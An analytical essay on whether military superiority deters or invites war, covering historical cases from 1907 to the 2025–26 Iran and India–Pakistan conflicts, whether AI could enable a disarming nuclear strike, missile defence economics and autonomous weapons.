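|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 by one side | 5 by the other | 10 |
| Very unequal | 6 | 1 | 7 |

In this example, superiority makes its holder slightly more aggressive and its rival much less so. The stronger side starts more fights than the weaker one, but unequal pairs still fight less than equal ones. If the real pattern is similar, superiority both deters the weaker side and tempts the stronger one, and its average effect on peace depends on which influence is larger.

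Both effects are small. By the chapter's estimates, a state that becomes twice as strong relative to its rival has about 6 percent higher odds of starting a confrontation, whereas being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23. The index is also based on soldiers, steel and population, so it leaves out most of what people mean by a technological edge and could easily rank Egypt above Israel in 1973.

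In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) examined the motives behind 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 and estimated that 29 percent, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive. The states that started these wars had on average less than half the power of the states they attacked, while states that attacked to overturn the status quo had at least twice the power of their victims. This suggests that strong states mostly attack because they see an opportunity and weak ones because they are afraid.

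Lindley's method is crude, however. He counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a state that accepted the status quo attacked one that did not. Many attackers are both ambitious and afraid, as Japan was in 1941, and this rule has no category for them. He also found that states that started wars won 73 percent of them in the 1800s but only 33 percent after 1945, so an apparent advantage has become a less reliable predictor of victory.

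### How rare preemptive wars are

Lindley could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones because his data did not record how close the feared attack was. Dan Reiter, another political scientist, did separate them and, according to the Carnegie Council, found only three preemptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. Even if all three belong on the list, they make up less than 4 percent of Lindley's 79 wars.

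Preemptive wars are rare partly because a government can seldom tell whether its rival's preparations are defensive. A government that strikes first also risks looking like the aggressor and losing the support of other countries. Preventive wars are much more common, though the evidence to justify them is usually weaker because they rest on a guess about the more distant future.

Reiter's finding that preemptive wars are rare casts doubt on the fear that two armed rivals will stumble into war because each expects the other to attack first. Such wars have been rare even though striking first with conventional forces has sometimes brought a large advantage. In 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a morning and won the war in six days. Leaders probably need very strong evidence that an attack is coming before they strike first. The finding is weaker evidence about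 nuclear forces, since a leader who waits too long to launch a conventional attack rarely risks losing the whole country.

### HMS Dreadnought and the German fleet

In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which made all earlier battleships obsolete because it was faster and had ten heavy guns instead of the usual four. Britain already had the world's largest navy, and German leaders feared that the British would sink their growing fleet before it was strong enough to resist.

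They were thinking of 1807, when the British bombarded Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet to keep it from Napoleon. Some British officers spoke of "Copenhagening" the Germans. Admiral John Fisher, who was behind the Dreadnought, suggested it to King Edward VII, who told him he must be mad. In January 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming caused a panic in the German port of Kiel, and parents kept their children home from school.

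Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed the German programme, had foreseen a "danger zone" of several years in which the fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it. He planned to avoid provoking Britain while he built more ships. Britain never attacked, and Germany did not strike first because it could not win at sea.

Britain's naval edge was smaller than it looked. The Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete, which devalued Britain's large lead in them, and Germany could start building the new type almost at once. Britain stayed ahead by spending heavily. This is fairly good evidence that superiority deterred at sea, since the weaker navy never seriously challenged the stronger one before 1914. But naval superiority did not keep Germany out of a land war, which German leaders hoped to win before a British blockade could hurt them.

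### Germany and Russia in 1914

Germany probably had the best army in Europe in 1914, and its leaders expected to lose that advantage. Russia planned to finish enlarging its army and building railways towards the German border by 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister a few weeks before the July crisis that Germany's enemies would be too strong in two or three years. He saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still win one.

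At a meeting in December 1912, Moltke called for war, "the sooner the better". Tirpitz asked for another year and a half, partly because the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea was still too narrow for the new battleships. Workers finished widening it in the summer of 1914.

When Russia mobilised at the end of July, Germany had a reason to move at once, because its plan required it to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east. This is why Reiter counts the war as preemptive, but Moltke's reasoning about 1917 was preventive. The short timetable fits Mearsheimer's theory, although Moltke privately worried that the war would be long. Historians still disagree about whether fear of Russia was Germany's main motive or an excuse for expansion. But Germany's military lead did not make its leaders feel safe, because they thought it was about to end.

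### Japan and the United States in 1941

The American economy was several times larger than Japan's, and in 1940 Congress had ordered a huge increase in the navy. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 percent of American strength at the end of 1941 to 30 percent by 1944. In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off oil exports to Japan after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States and had stocks for less than two years.

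Japan could have regained its supply by giving up much of what it had won in China, but its leaders refused to consider this. According to Mueller, they persuaded themselves that a series of lightning attacks would demoralise the Americans and British into accepting an armistice. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and surrendered in 1945.

Mearsheimer calls Japan's 1941 attack on the United States a classic case of a state going to war despite poor odds. American strength failed to deter Japan because the embargo made peace look worse than a desperate war, and because most of that strength did not exist yet. The United States had kept its Pacific fleet in Hawaii as a warning, which put the fleet within reach of a surprise attack. A defender that expects a large advantage in three years may be in more danger than one that already has it.

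### Egypt and Israel in 1973

Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967 and had a far better air force. Its intelligence officers believed Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft and missiles to hit Israeli airfields. They were right that Egypt could not win a full war, and they assumed it would therefore not start one.

Egyptian President Anwar Sadat had a more limited aim. On 6 October 1973 Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and occupied a strip of the east bank, where Soviet-made missiles could protect them from Israeli aircraft. The plan worked until 14 October, when they advanced beyond the missiles' range and lost about 250 tanks. Israeli forces then crossed the canal and cut off an Egyptian army.

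Egypt lost on the battlefield, but the war helped Sadat get what he wanted. Negotiations followed, and Israel returned the whole of Sinai under the 1979 peace treaty. Israel probably had a few nuclear weapons, but they did not deter the attack either. Sadat may have reasoned that Israel would not use them over occupied desert.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, scientists and senior commanders on 13 June 2025. It called the strikes "pre-emptive" and said Iran was "closer than ever to obtaining a nuclear weapon", according to the parliamentary briefing reprinted in Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025). Iran denied that it was developing nuclear weapons. Since Israel was worried about a future weapon, the attack was preventive rather than pre-emptive. American bombers hit three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a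 ceasefire followed two days later.

The second attack was much larger. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began strikes that they said were meant to change Iran's regime and destroy its nuclear and missile programmes. The strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) notes that the Iranian government was arguably at its weakest for years when the strikes began, and that a mediator had just reported progress in talks. RUSI's *US and Israeli Strikes on Iran* (2026) judged that Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, seemed to think Iran was weak enough for air power alone to be enough.

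Superiority made both attacks possible. Iran had built up its missiles partly to deter attacks like these, but good air defences reduced the damage it could inflict in response. Britain's foreign secretary told Parliament on 17 March that Iran had fired over 900 missiles and 3,000 drones across 13 countries, and that defenders had intercepted the vast majority (Hansard, 2026). Mearsheimer pointed out in 2018 that North Korea's nuclear weapons made an American attack on it unlikely, and other governments may notice the contrast with Iran.

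The quick victory did not come. Khamenei's son succeeded him within days, and Iran closed most of the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for the world's oil. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) lists a ceasefire in April, a memorandum of understanding in June and renewed fighting in July. By late August the war was draining American military stocks, as Ben Ari reported in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026). In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and talks had stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

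The side with overwhelming conventional superiority could kill Iran's leader but could not force his successors to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Its superiority also did not deter Iran and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah from retaliating. Once Iran's government believed its survival was at stake, it had little to gain from holding back.

It is too early to say how far the strikes set back the nuclear programme. Only eight months after the campaign of June 2025, the attackers decided to attack again. The strikes have also made Iran harder to monitor. In November 2026 the UN's nuclear agency was still asking for access to an important site, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, worse information gives Iran more reason to arm in secret and its enemies more reason to attack without evidence.

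### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Indian tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites that it said belonged to militant groups. India's defence ministry called the strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said they had hit no Pakistani military facilities.

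India spends more than eight times as much as Pakistan on its military, but the first night went badly for India. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian jets, and American officials later told Reuters that a Chinese-made fighter had shot down at least two. India's most senior officer, General Anil Chauhan, admitted at the end of May that India had lost aircraft, but did not say how many. Neither government could have known how Pakistan's new Chinese jets and missiles would perform.

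The fighting grew over the next three days, with missiles, artillery and large numbers of drones. On 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one near the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases. Pakistani officials announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that one was planned. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire the same day. Trump took credit for it, but India insisted that it had arranged the ceasefire directly with Pakistan.

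India's conventional superiority did not prevent the attack in April, whoever ordered it, because it is hard to deter gunmen on foot with an air force. Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not prevent the Indian strikes either, though they probably helped to keep India's aims small, since neither army tried to invade. But in four days the Indian campaign expanded from militant camps to air bases with a probable nuclear role, so it is risky to call it limited.

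### Wars that nobody started

Nearly all these cases are wars so, like the record of nuclear crises, they leave out the challenges that weaker states considered and dropped. Superiority may therefore deter better than these cases suggest. Mueller stresses that deterrence rarely fails and that most states leave their neighbours alone even when nobody is trying hard to deter them.

*The Balance of Power and War* counts every pair of states in every year, so it includes the peaceful years. But most pairs, such as Bolivia and Botswana, have nothing to fight about, so peace between them is not evidence for any theory of deterrence. Researchers try to account for this by controlling for distance, shared borders and the presence of a major power, which are rough proxies for whether a pair has a dispute.

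Other researchers look for attacks that leaders seriously considered. In 1984 Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 54 cases in which one state threatened another's ally or partner, including cases where the threatening state then backed down. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein later rejected most of these cases, often because they saw no sign that the supposed attacker intended to attack. T. V. Paul's book also includes ratings of cases in which a weaker state considered war and decided against it. Comparing these with his six wars is a better test than studying the wars alone, though the ratings depend on his judgment.

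Archives can also show why a stronger state held back. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, Britain and France could probably have forced them out. Levy's commentary on studies of preventive war describes Scott Silverstone's finding that British leaders feared an attack would not solve the German problem and would leave behind a settlement that people saw as illegitimate. A statistical study would record 1936 as a year of peace between a stronger side and a weaker one, even though German weakness did not keep the peace. Germany used the next three years to rearm.

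## Could AI let one state disarm a nuclear rival?

The United States and Israel could bomb Iran in 2025 and 2026 partly because Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in reply. If the United States attacked Russia or China, it would put its own cities at risk unless it could first destroy or block almost every warhead. Jervis and Waltz thought this very unlikely once both sides had secure nuclear forces. If AI let one state do this, it and its rival would no longer be mutually vulnerable, and it would have an advantage that neither superpower had in the Cold War.

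In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming attack realistic by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to destroy the rival's silos, find its mobile launchers and submarines, and intercept any missiles that survived. It would also have to prevent the rival from launching on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before any warhead lands. Pimpale thinks all of this is already physically possible and that only cost has ruled it out.

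### Why destroying most of the weapons is not enough

Suppose the rival has five missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 59 percent chance of destroying all five (0.9⁵). At 99 percent each, the chance rises to 95 percent, which still leaves a 5 percent risk that at least one submarine escapes. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

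The chances of sinking each submarine may not be independent. If the attacker relies on one kind of sensor, that sensor may work against all five submarines or fail against all five. The attacker could then succeed up to 90 percent of the time, but when it failed it would face five submarines instead of one. Dependence can also hurt the attacker. If sinking the first submarine alerts the others and cuts the chance of sinking each of them to 80 percent, the attacker sinks all five only 37 percent of the time. Planners would have to guess which case was closer to reality, because nobody can rehearse the attack on a rival's real submarines.

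The same multiplication applies across types of weapon. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of eliminating each force (submarines, mobile launchers and silos) has only an 86 percent chance of eliminating all three.

Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, concludes that an attack would be easiest in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a handful of submarines are at sea. But Gavin pointed out that surprise attacks unconnected to a political dispute are extremely rare, and a rival that saw a dispute getting worse could greatly increase the number of hidden targets by sending its launchers and submarines out.

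### Silos

Silos are easy to find, and they protect missiles only if an enemy cannot land a warhead very close to them. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. An attacker in 1985 would have needed 25 such warheads to have the same chance of destroying the silo as one warhead gave it in 2017.

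The results for a field of 200 silos, if each warhead has an independent 90 percent chance, are:

| Warheads fired at each silo | Warheads needed | Silos that survive on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | Almost zero |
| 2 | 400 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 600 | 0.2 | 82% |

This change came mostly from better guidance and navigation, with little help from AI. AI might improve accuracy further, and Pimpale expects average errors to shrink to a few metres. Attackers could then use much smaller warheads that cause little fallout, and he estimates that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. He thinks this would make leaders more willing to order one. His estimate assumes that the attack works. If even a few of the target's missiles survived and hit the attacker's cities, far more of the attacker's own people would die.

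The number of available warheads still seriously limits a disarming strike. In their 2006 study of a US attack on Russia, Lieber and Press counted 799 targets and calculated that attacking them would take 2,890 warheads. The United States now deploys about 1,770. Greater accuracy would reduce the number needed, but a rival can increase it again by building more silos than it has missiles, since the attacker must hit the empty ones too.

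### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or under cloud cover. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. American satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved much since then and now collect more data than human analysts can examine.

AI is well suited to finding launchers. Winter-Levy points out that China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training a program to recognise them. Radar satellites can also take images through cloud and at night. If software narrowed the area where a launcher might be, the attacker would need fewer warheads to cover it.

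A mobile missile launcher is hard to hit because it keeps moving while the weapon is in the air. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square kilometres after ten minutes, compared with about 13 after two minutes. Geist and Lohn (2018) used a model that allows for this movement in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a study for RAND. With a flight time of ten minutes, the attacker needed three of the most powerful American submarine warheads, or five smaller ones, to cover one launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do the same. From only a few minutes away, even conventional weapons might be enough.

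So even with perfect tracking, the attacker would have to put weapons close to the launchers, where the rival could see them, or guide the weapons to a moving target in their last moments of flight.

Cheap countermeasures work well against attempts to track launchers. The defender can hang netting over roads, drive its launchers faster or build decoys. If a state with 100 launchers adds 300 convincing decoys, an attacker that needs three warheads for each target has to fire 1,200 instead of 300. The defender can also try to fool the software. When RAND brought experts together in 2017, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought AI could track a rival's launchers. A group that included a leading AI researcher disagreed, because people can trick image-recognition programs with very small changes to an image. AI is far better at recognising images now than it was in 2017, so the question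 is worth testing again, but AI can also help design decoys.

### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest target. Seawater absorbs radar and most radio waves, and modern submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. The United States once tracked Soviet missile submarines very well. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled that "we could do a body count" of them. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and the earlier ones had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China.

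Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, calculates how long a search would take. Ten attack submarines hunting five missile submarines would find all five within 180 days 77 percent of the time. Within 60 days they would do so only about 10 percent of the time. These figures fit a simple model of random search, which also gives results for other periods:

| Length of search | Chance of finding any one submarine | Chance of finding all five |
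|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 15% | About 0.01% |
| 60 days | 63% | 10% |
| 180 days | 95% | 77% |
| 360 days | Over 99% | 99% |

To find all five within one day, 95 percent of the time, the hunters would have to search about 275 times faster. They would then have to follow each one until the attack. Ten attack submarines are also a fifth of the 50 the United States had in 2022, and it would need them for other tasks in a war over Taiwan. The hunters could instead follow each missile submarine from the day it leaves port. Stefanick considers this the most plausible plan, but it occupies many attack submarines for years.

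Pimpale hopes to avoid the slow search by looking from space. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's surface wake, and he writes that lasers of certain frequencies can reveal a submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow any submarine they find. AI would combine the faint signals from all these sensors and let the drones operate on their own for longer.

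Stefanick examines the same sensors and is much less impressed. Chinese researchers who simulated radar images of wakes found that the chance of detection fell sharply when a submarine was slow or deep, or when the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. Clouds block lasers, and they cover between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. A weak light pointed upwards from the surface could also jam a laser sensor or create false targets.

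False alarms are an even more basic problem. Suppose satellites check 30 million square kilometres of ocean one square kilometre at a time, with only one false alarm per million checks. Each sweep would produce about 30 false alarms, while the United States has only 14 ballistic missile submarines. If the operators make the system less sensitive, they get fewer false alarms but miss more submarines. Better software can improve this trade-off, but it can't recover a signal that the sensor never picked up.

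The defender can use most of the same technology, often more easily. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected waters near home, known as bastions, where they can put sensors on the seabed and send out drones that return to shore to recharge. They can also collect years of data on the local noise, which would make their AI better at spotting intruders. If the sensors in a bastion detect an intruding submarine at three times the rate at which it detects its target, the defender will find the intruder first three times out of four. A missile submarine that suspects it is being followed can lead its pursuer past these sensors. The defender can also use decoys, which may be as simple as an underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine.

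Which state is ahead also matters. The United States would have to search bastions whose rough location it already knows, while China would have to search Atlantic and Pacific patrol areas roughly ten times as large. American submarines should therefore stay hidden longer than Chinese or Russian ones. In the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press had no technically valid basis for suggesting that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable.

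Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, but he also expects the United States and its rivals to improve their sensors at about the same pace. Pimpale's longer study disputes the second expectation, since a state with much better AI might do many years of research before its rival could respond. This is a fair objection to the 20-year forecast, but it is weaker against Stefanick's points about noise, cloud and distance, which would hinder the leading state however good its software was.

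### Attacking before the rival can launch

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile on a low path from a submarine near the coast could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. In that time, the victim's sensors would have to detect the attack and alert its leaders. The leaders would have to identify the attacker and send the launch order, and the crews would have to fire the missiles and get them clear of the silos. A long enough delay at any step could allow the attack to destroy the missiles before they launched. In 2006 Lieber and Press assumed that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes.

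States differ in their stated readiness to launch on warning. An American official said in 1997 that US policy was to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating. Russia's 2024 policy allows nuclear use on reliable information that a massive air or missile attack has crossed its border. A Chinese military text also permits a launch before enemy warheads arrive.

Pimpale thinks this part of a disarming attack depends least on AI, since the submarines and missiles already exist. AI could help plan the operation and keep it secret. Secrecy would be difficult because moving the attacker's forces into place would take months, and a single leak could put the rival on alert.

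A rival can respond by deciding faster whether to launch, but this makes a false alarm more dangerous. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was once told by phone in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned from a second call that it was a mistake. The safer response is to keep enough weapons that can survive an attack, so that leaders don't have to decide in ten minutes.

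### Cutting off orders

An attacker that couldn't destroy all of a rival's weapons might still try to block the order to use them. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. Orders to submarines are among the easiest to interrupt, because only very low radio frequencies travel far through seawater. The land stations that transmit at these frequencies are large, fixed targets. Aircraft can replace them but transmit with about a ninth of the power, so an enemy could jam their signals more easily.

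Blocking a launch order may only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. Russia's Perimeter system reportedly passes authority to surviving officers if it loses contact with Moscow. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

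AI could help an attacker most with hacking. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take full control of a warning system but could confuse or delay a response, and he points to the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at finding software flaws. Winter-Levy also considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, and the hardest to judge. But the defender can use AI to find and repair the same flaws, and testing an attack on the real network risks discovery. A discovered intrusion might look like the start of a nuclear attack.

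Future AI systems might find mathematical weaknesses in the cryptography that protects a government's messages. If one state secretly found such a weakness, its rival might keep relying on cryptography that no longer worked.

Governments may also create new weaknesses by bringing AI into nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to do so. Geist and Lohn explain that an enemy could mislead such a system by corrupting its training data, or by moving forces in a pattern that the system would misread. An attacker that believed it had found such a pattern might expect its missiles to go unnoticed.

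### Golden Dome and the missiles that remain

Missile defence lets an attacker miss some of its rival's missiles in a first strike, because it may be able to intercept them after launch. Pimpale's longer study puts the current American defence against intercontinental missiles at 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at every warhead, it could engage 11 warheads, and it would stop all 11 about 63 percent of the time, assuming there were no decoys and each interceptor's chance of a hit was independent of the others. This defence might be enough against North Korea, but a single Russian submarine could launch enough warheads to overwhelm it.

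Golden Dome, the missile shield Trump ordered in January 2025, is meant to stop ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles from any country. It would include interceptors in orbit to hit missiles soon after launch, when they are hot and easy to see and have not yet released their decoys. The United States planned a similar system, called Brilliant Pebbles, in the 1980s but abandoned it because of the cost.

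In May 2025 Trump said the shield would cost $175 billion and would work before the end of his term. That summer Congress provided about $25 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbiting interceptors alone would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, even if they only had to stop one or two North Korean missiles. Winter-Levy gives an unofficial figure of about $3.5 trillion, 20 times Trump's, for a system that might stop North Korea's whole arsenal but not Russia's. In June 2026 Pimpale said the United States was still pursuing the orbiting interceptors.

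Russia and China called the project "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement in May 2025. They have reason to worry even about a partial shield, since Kent and Thaler's stability index was lowest for defences of medium strength.

Russia and China began developing ways around American missile defences long before Golden Dome. In 2015 Russian television showed a design for a nuclear-powered underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that would carry a huge warhead to the American coast. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels part of the way around the Earth in orbit, so it can approach from an unexpected direction. States can also fire many missiles at once, surround real warheads with cheap decoys or use missiles that manoeuvre. Missile defences, however good, would not stop a bomb hidden in a harbour.

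### Could AI make defence cheaper than attack?

Whether Golden Dome could ever stop a large attack depends partly on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for another weapon with what the other side pays to stop it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which gives the side building missiles a large advantage. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the side building interceptors.

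But this example depends on a hundredfold fall in price, and Pimpale predicts only a tenfold fall, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

He supports his prediction with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development, and about another fifth on administration and sales. Much of this is office work that AI might do. But even if AI eliminated all of these costs, the companies would still have to pay for production, which makes up 31 to 51 percent of their spending, so total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold fall would also require cutting production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

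Pimpale's best answer is that the price of parts covers a lot of office work. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Large orders would spread the cost of design and testing over more units. A tenfold fall in price is therefore conceivable for some equipment, but not yet likely for a whole missile shield, which also needs launches, fuel, factories and years of tests.

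Stopping one missile also costs more than the price of one interceptor. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so most are out of range when a missile takes off. If only one in 100 is close enough, the defender has to put 100 in orbit for each extra missile that the rival can fire at the same time from the same place. At $100,000 each, those 100 cost $10 million, so a hundredfold fall in price only restores Pimpale's original ratio. Interceptors designed to hit the missile once it is in space have more time to reach it, but they have to deal with decoys.

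A missile shield is more useful for a disarming first strike than for defending against a surprise attack, because a state that strikes first only has to stop the missiles it failed to destroy. Pimpale's longer study describes a hypothetical shield of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. A rival would see a constellation of that size long before it was complete.

### Who can adapt faster?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI probably won't destroy the ability of major nuclear powers to retaliate. An attacker has to solve every problem at once without a full test, and fails if the defender keeps even a few weapons safe. Many of the defender's best measures, such as netting and decoys, need no advanced AI. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a program that showed the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons, and whether he would risk the country on it.

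Pimpale replies that the leading state could adapt faster. In a longer study, he estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could prepare a disarming attack in two to five years. He expects new satellites to take at least a year or two and new submarines five to seven years, even with AI doing most of the design. A threatened state therefore couldn't replace its submarines in time, but it could send more of them to sea, disperse its launchers and build decoys much sooner.

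The most worrying case is a sudden improvement in software that interprets data the leading state already collects. The rival might not notice it, because it wouldn't require thousands of new satellites. Winter-Levy accepts that such a breakthrough could make the rival temporarily vulnerable, especially if AI began to improve very quickly. He adds that armed forces usually take much longer to adopt a new technology than engineers take to invent it, and that leaders would have to trust the new system before they used it. That need for trust would protect the rival only as long as the leaders were cautious.

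The danger also depends on the size of the rival's arsenal. Lieber and Press expect the strongest states to keep forces that can survive an attack, while weaker ones struggle to do so. North Korea has few warheads and no large fleet of quiet submarines, so a modest improvement in tracking could put most of its weapons at risk. Russia's far larger force is spread across silos, trucks, submarines and bombers, so even a nearly perfect attack could leave it able to destroy several cities.

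Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its ability to strike enemy nuclear forces, since the technology is advancing anyway and could limit the damage from a war. But they warn that this may set off arms races and push rivals into dangerous ways of deploying their weapons. They also argue against further cuts in nuclear arms, because a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets. This last argument holds for any state that relies on having many weapons to survive an attack, including China.

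### When belief is enough

Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking a rival's nuclear launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that a system that almost works might be even more dangerous than one that does.

A state needs far more confidence in a disarming strike to launch one than its rival needs to feel threatened by it. Suppose both governments think the leading state has a 50 percent chance of destroying all its rival's weapons. Attacking would be reckless, since the leading state would face an even chance of retaliation. But the same odds could leave the rival defenceless, so it has good reason to build more warheads or prepare to fire on weaker evidence of an attack. If the leading state's chance were close to 100 percent and everyone knew it, the rival might have to give way, whereas when the outcome is in doubt, the rival is afraid but still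 able to respond.

Russia has already reacted in this way. Geist and Lohn report that around 2000 Russia expected to rely on mobile missiles and scrap the large silo-based ones it had inherited from the Soviet Union. It later started building a new heavy silo-based missile, the Sarmat, apparently because it feared that the United States might learn to find the mobile missiles. The Sarmat carries several warheads and probably wouldn't survive an attack in its silo, so Russia would have to launch it quickly. Russia's fear of being tracked thus produced a more dangerous force, though American sensors may never have been able to track most of its mobile missiles.

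Supporters of superiority may see an opportunity in a rival's fear of being disarmed. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that a state could use a suspected disarming capability to win concessions without attacking, but they also warn that the pressure could provoke a war. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) similarly warns that losing secure retaliatory forces could create "dangerous escalatory pressures", and proposes looking at diplomatic as well as military ways to preserve those forces.

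The leading state can't easily calm such fears, because it is hard to prove that it can't find a rival's hidden weapons. It can accept limits on equipment that others can see. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep weapons suited to attacking mobile launchers a certain distance away from them, because such attacks work best from close range. A treaty could also limit interceptors in orbit or some kinds of satellite. But a rival couldn't tell from satellite photographs how well American software interprets the images that the United States already has.

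## What autonomous weapons do to stability in a crisis

AI may never expose every missile submarine, but armed forces already use it in conventional wars. An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets without further human action once somebody switches it on. Few drones in Ukraine met that definition in 2024. After a visit there, Scharre (2024) reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that people piloted most of them remotely, so both armies tried to jam the radio link.

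Jamming gives each side a reason to let drones finish attacks by themselves. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that communications will be poor or absent in most future operations. Autonomy may therefore spread even if no government particularly wants to hand decisions to machines.

### Less time to decide

AI can cut the time for some military decisions from days to minutes, according to CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. If one side's weapons react in seconds, a side that waits for an officer to approve each shot may lose its ships before it fires. Both sides then have reason to delegate more decisions to machines. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a government that could lose a conventional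 war very quickly may fear it will have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It may then prepare to launch them on warning, or give commanders advance permission to fire them.

Losing time matters because leaders need it to check whether a warning is real. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a nuclear attack is under way. Its sensors detect 95 percent of real attacks but give a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no attack. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack rises to 16 percent. If there is time for a second, independent check, it would expose most false alarms and, in those cases, bring the estimate back to about 1 percent.

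Whether 16 percent is enough to justify a first strike depends on the earlier threshold, (F − N)/(S − N), where F and S are the losses from striking first and being struck first, and N is the loss without nuclear war. A rapid conventional defeat raises N:

| Nuclear forces | F | S | Threshold if N is 0 | Threshold if N is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides can retaliate | 90 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
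| Striking first saves a lot | 20 | 60 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Only a state in the bottom row that was also losing the conventional war would have reason to strike on a single unchecked alarm. Machine speed is therefore most dangerous where retaliatory forces are weak or a first strike is tempting, which supports the advice of those who favour mutual vulnerability. Horowitz reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He expects states that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI, and thinks North Korea or Pakistan may find automation more tempting.

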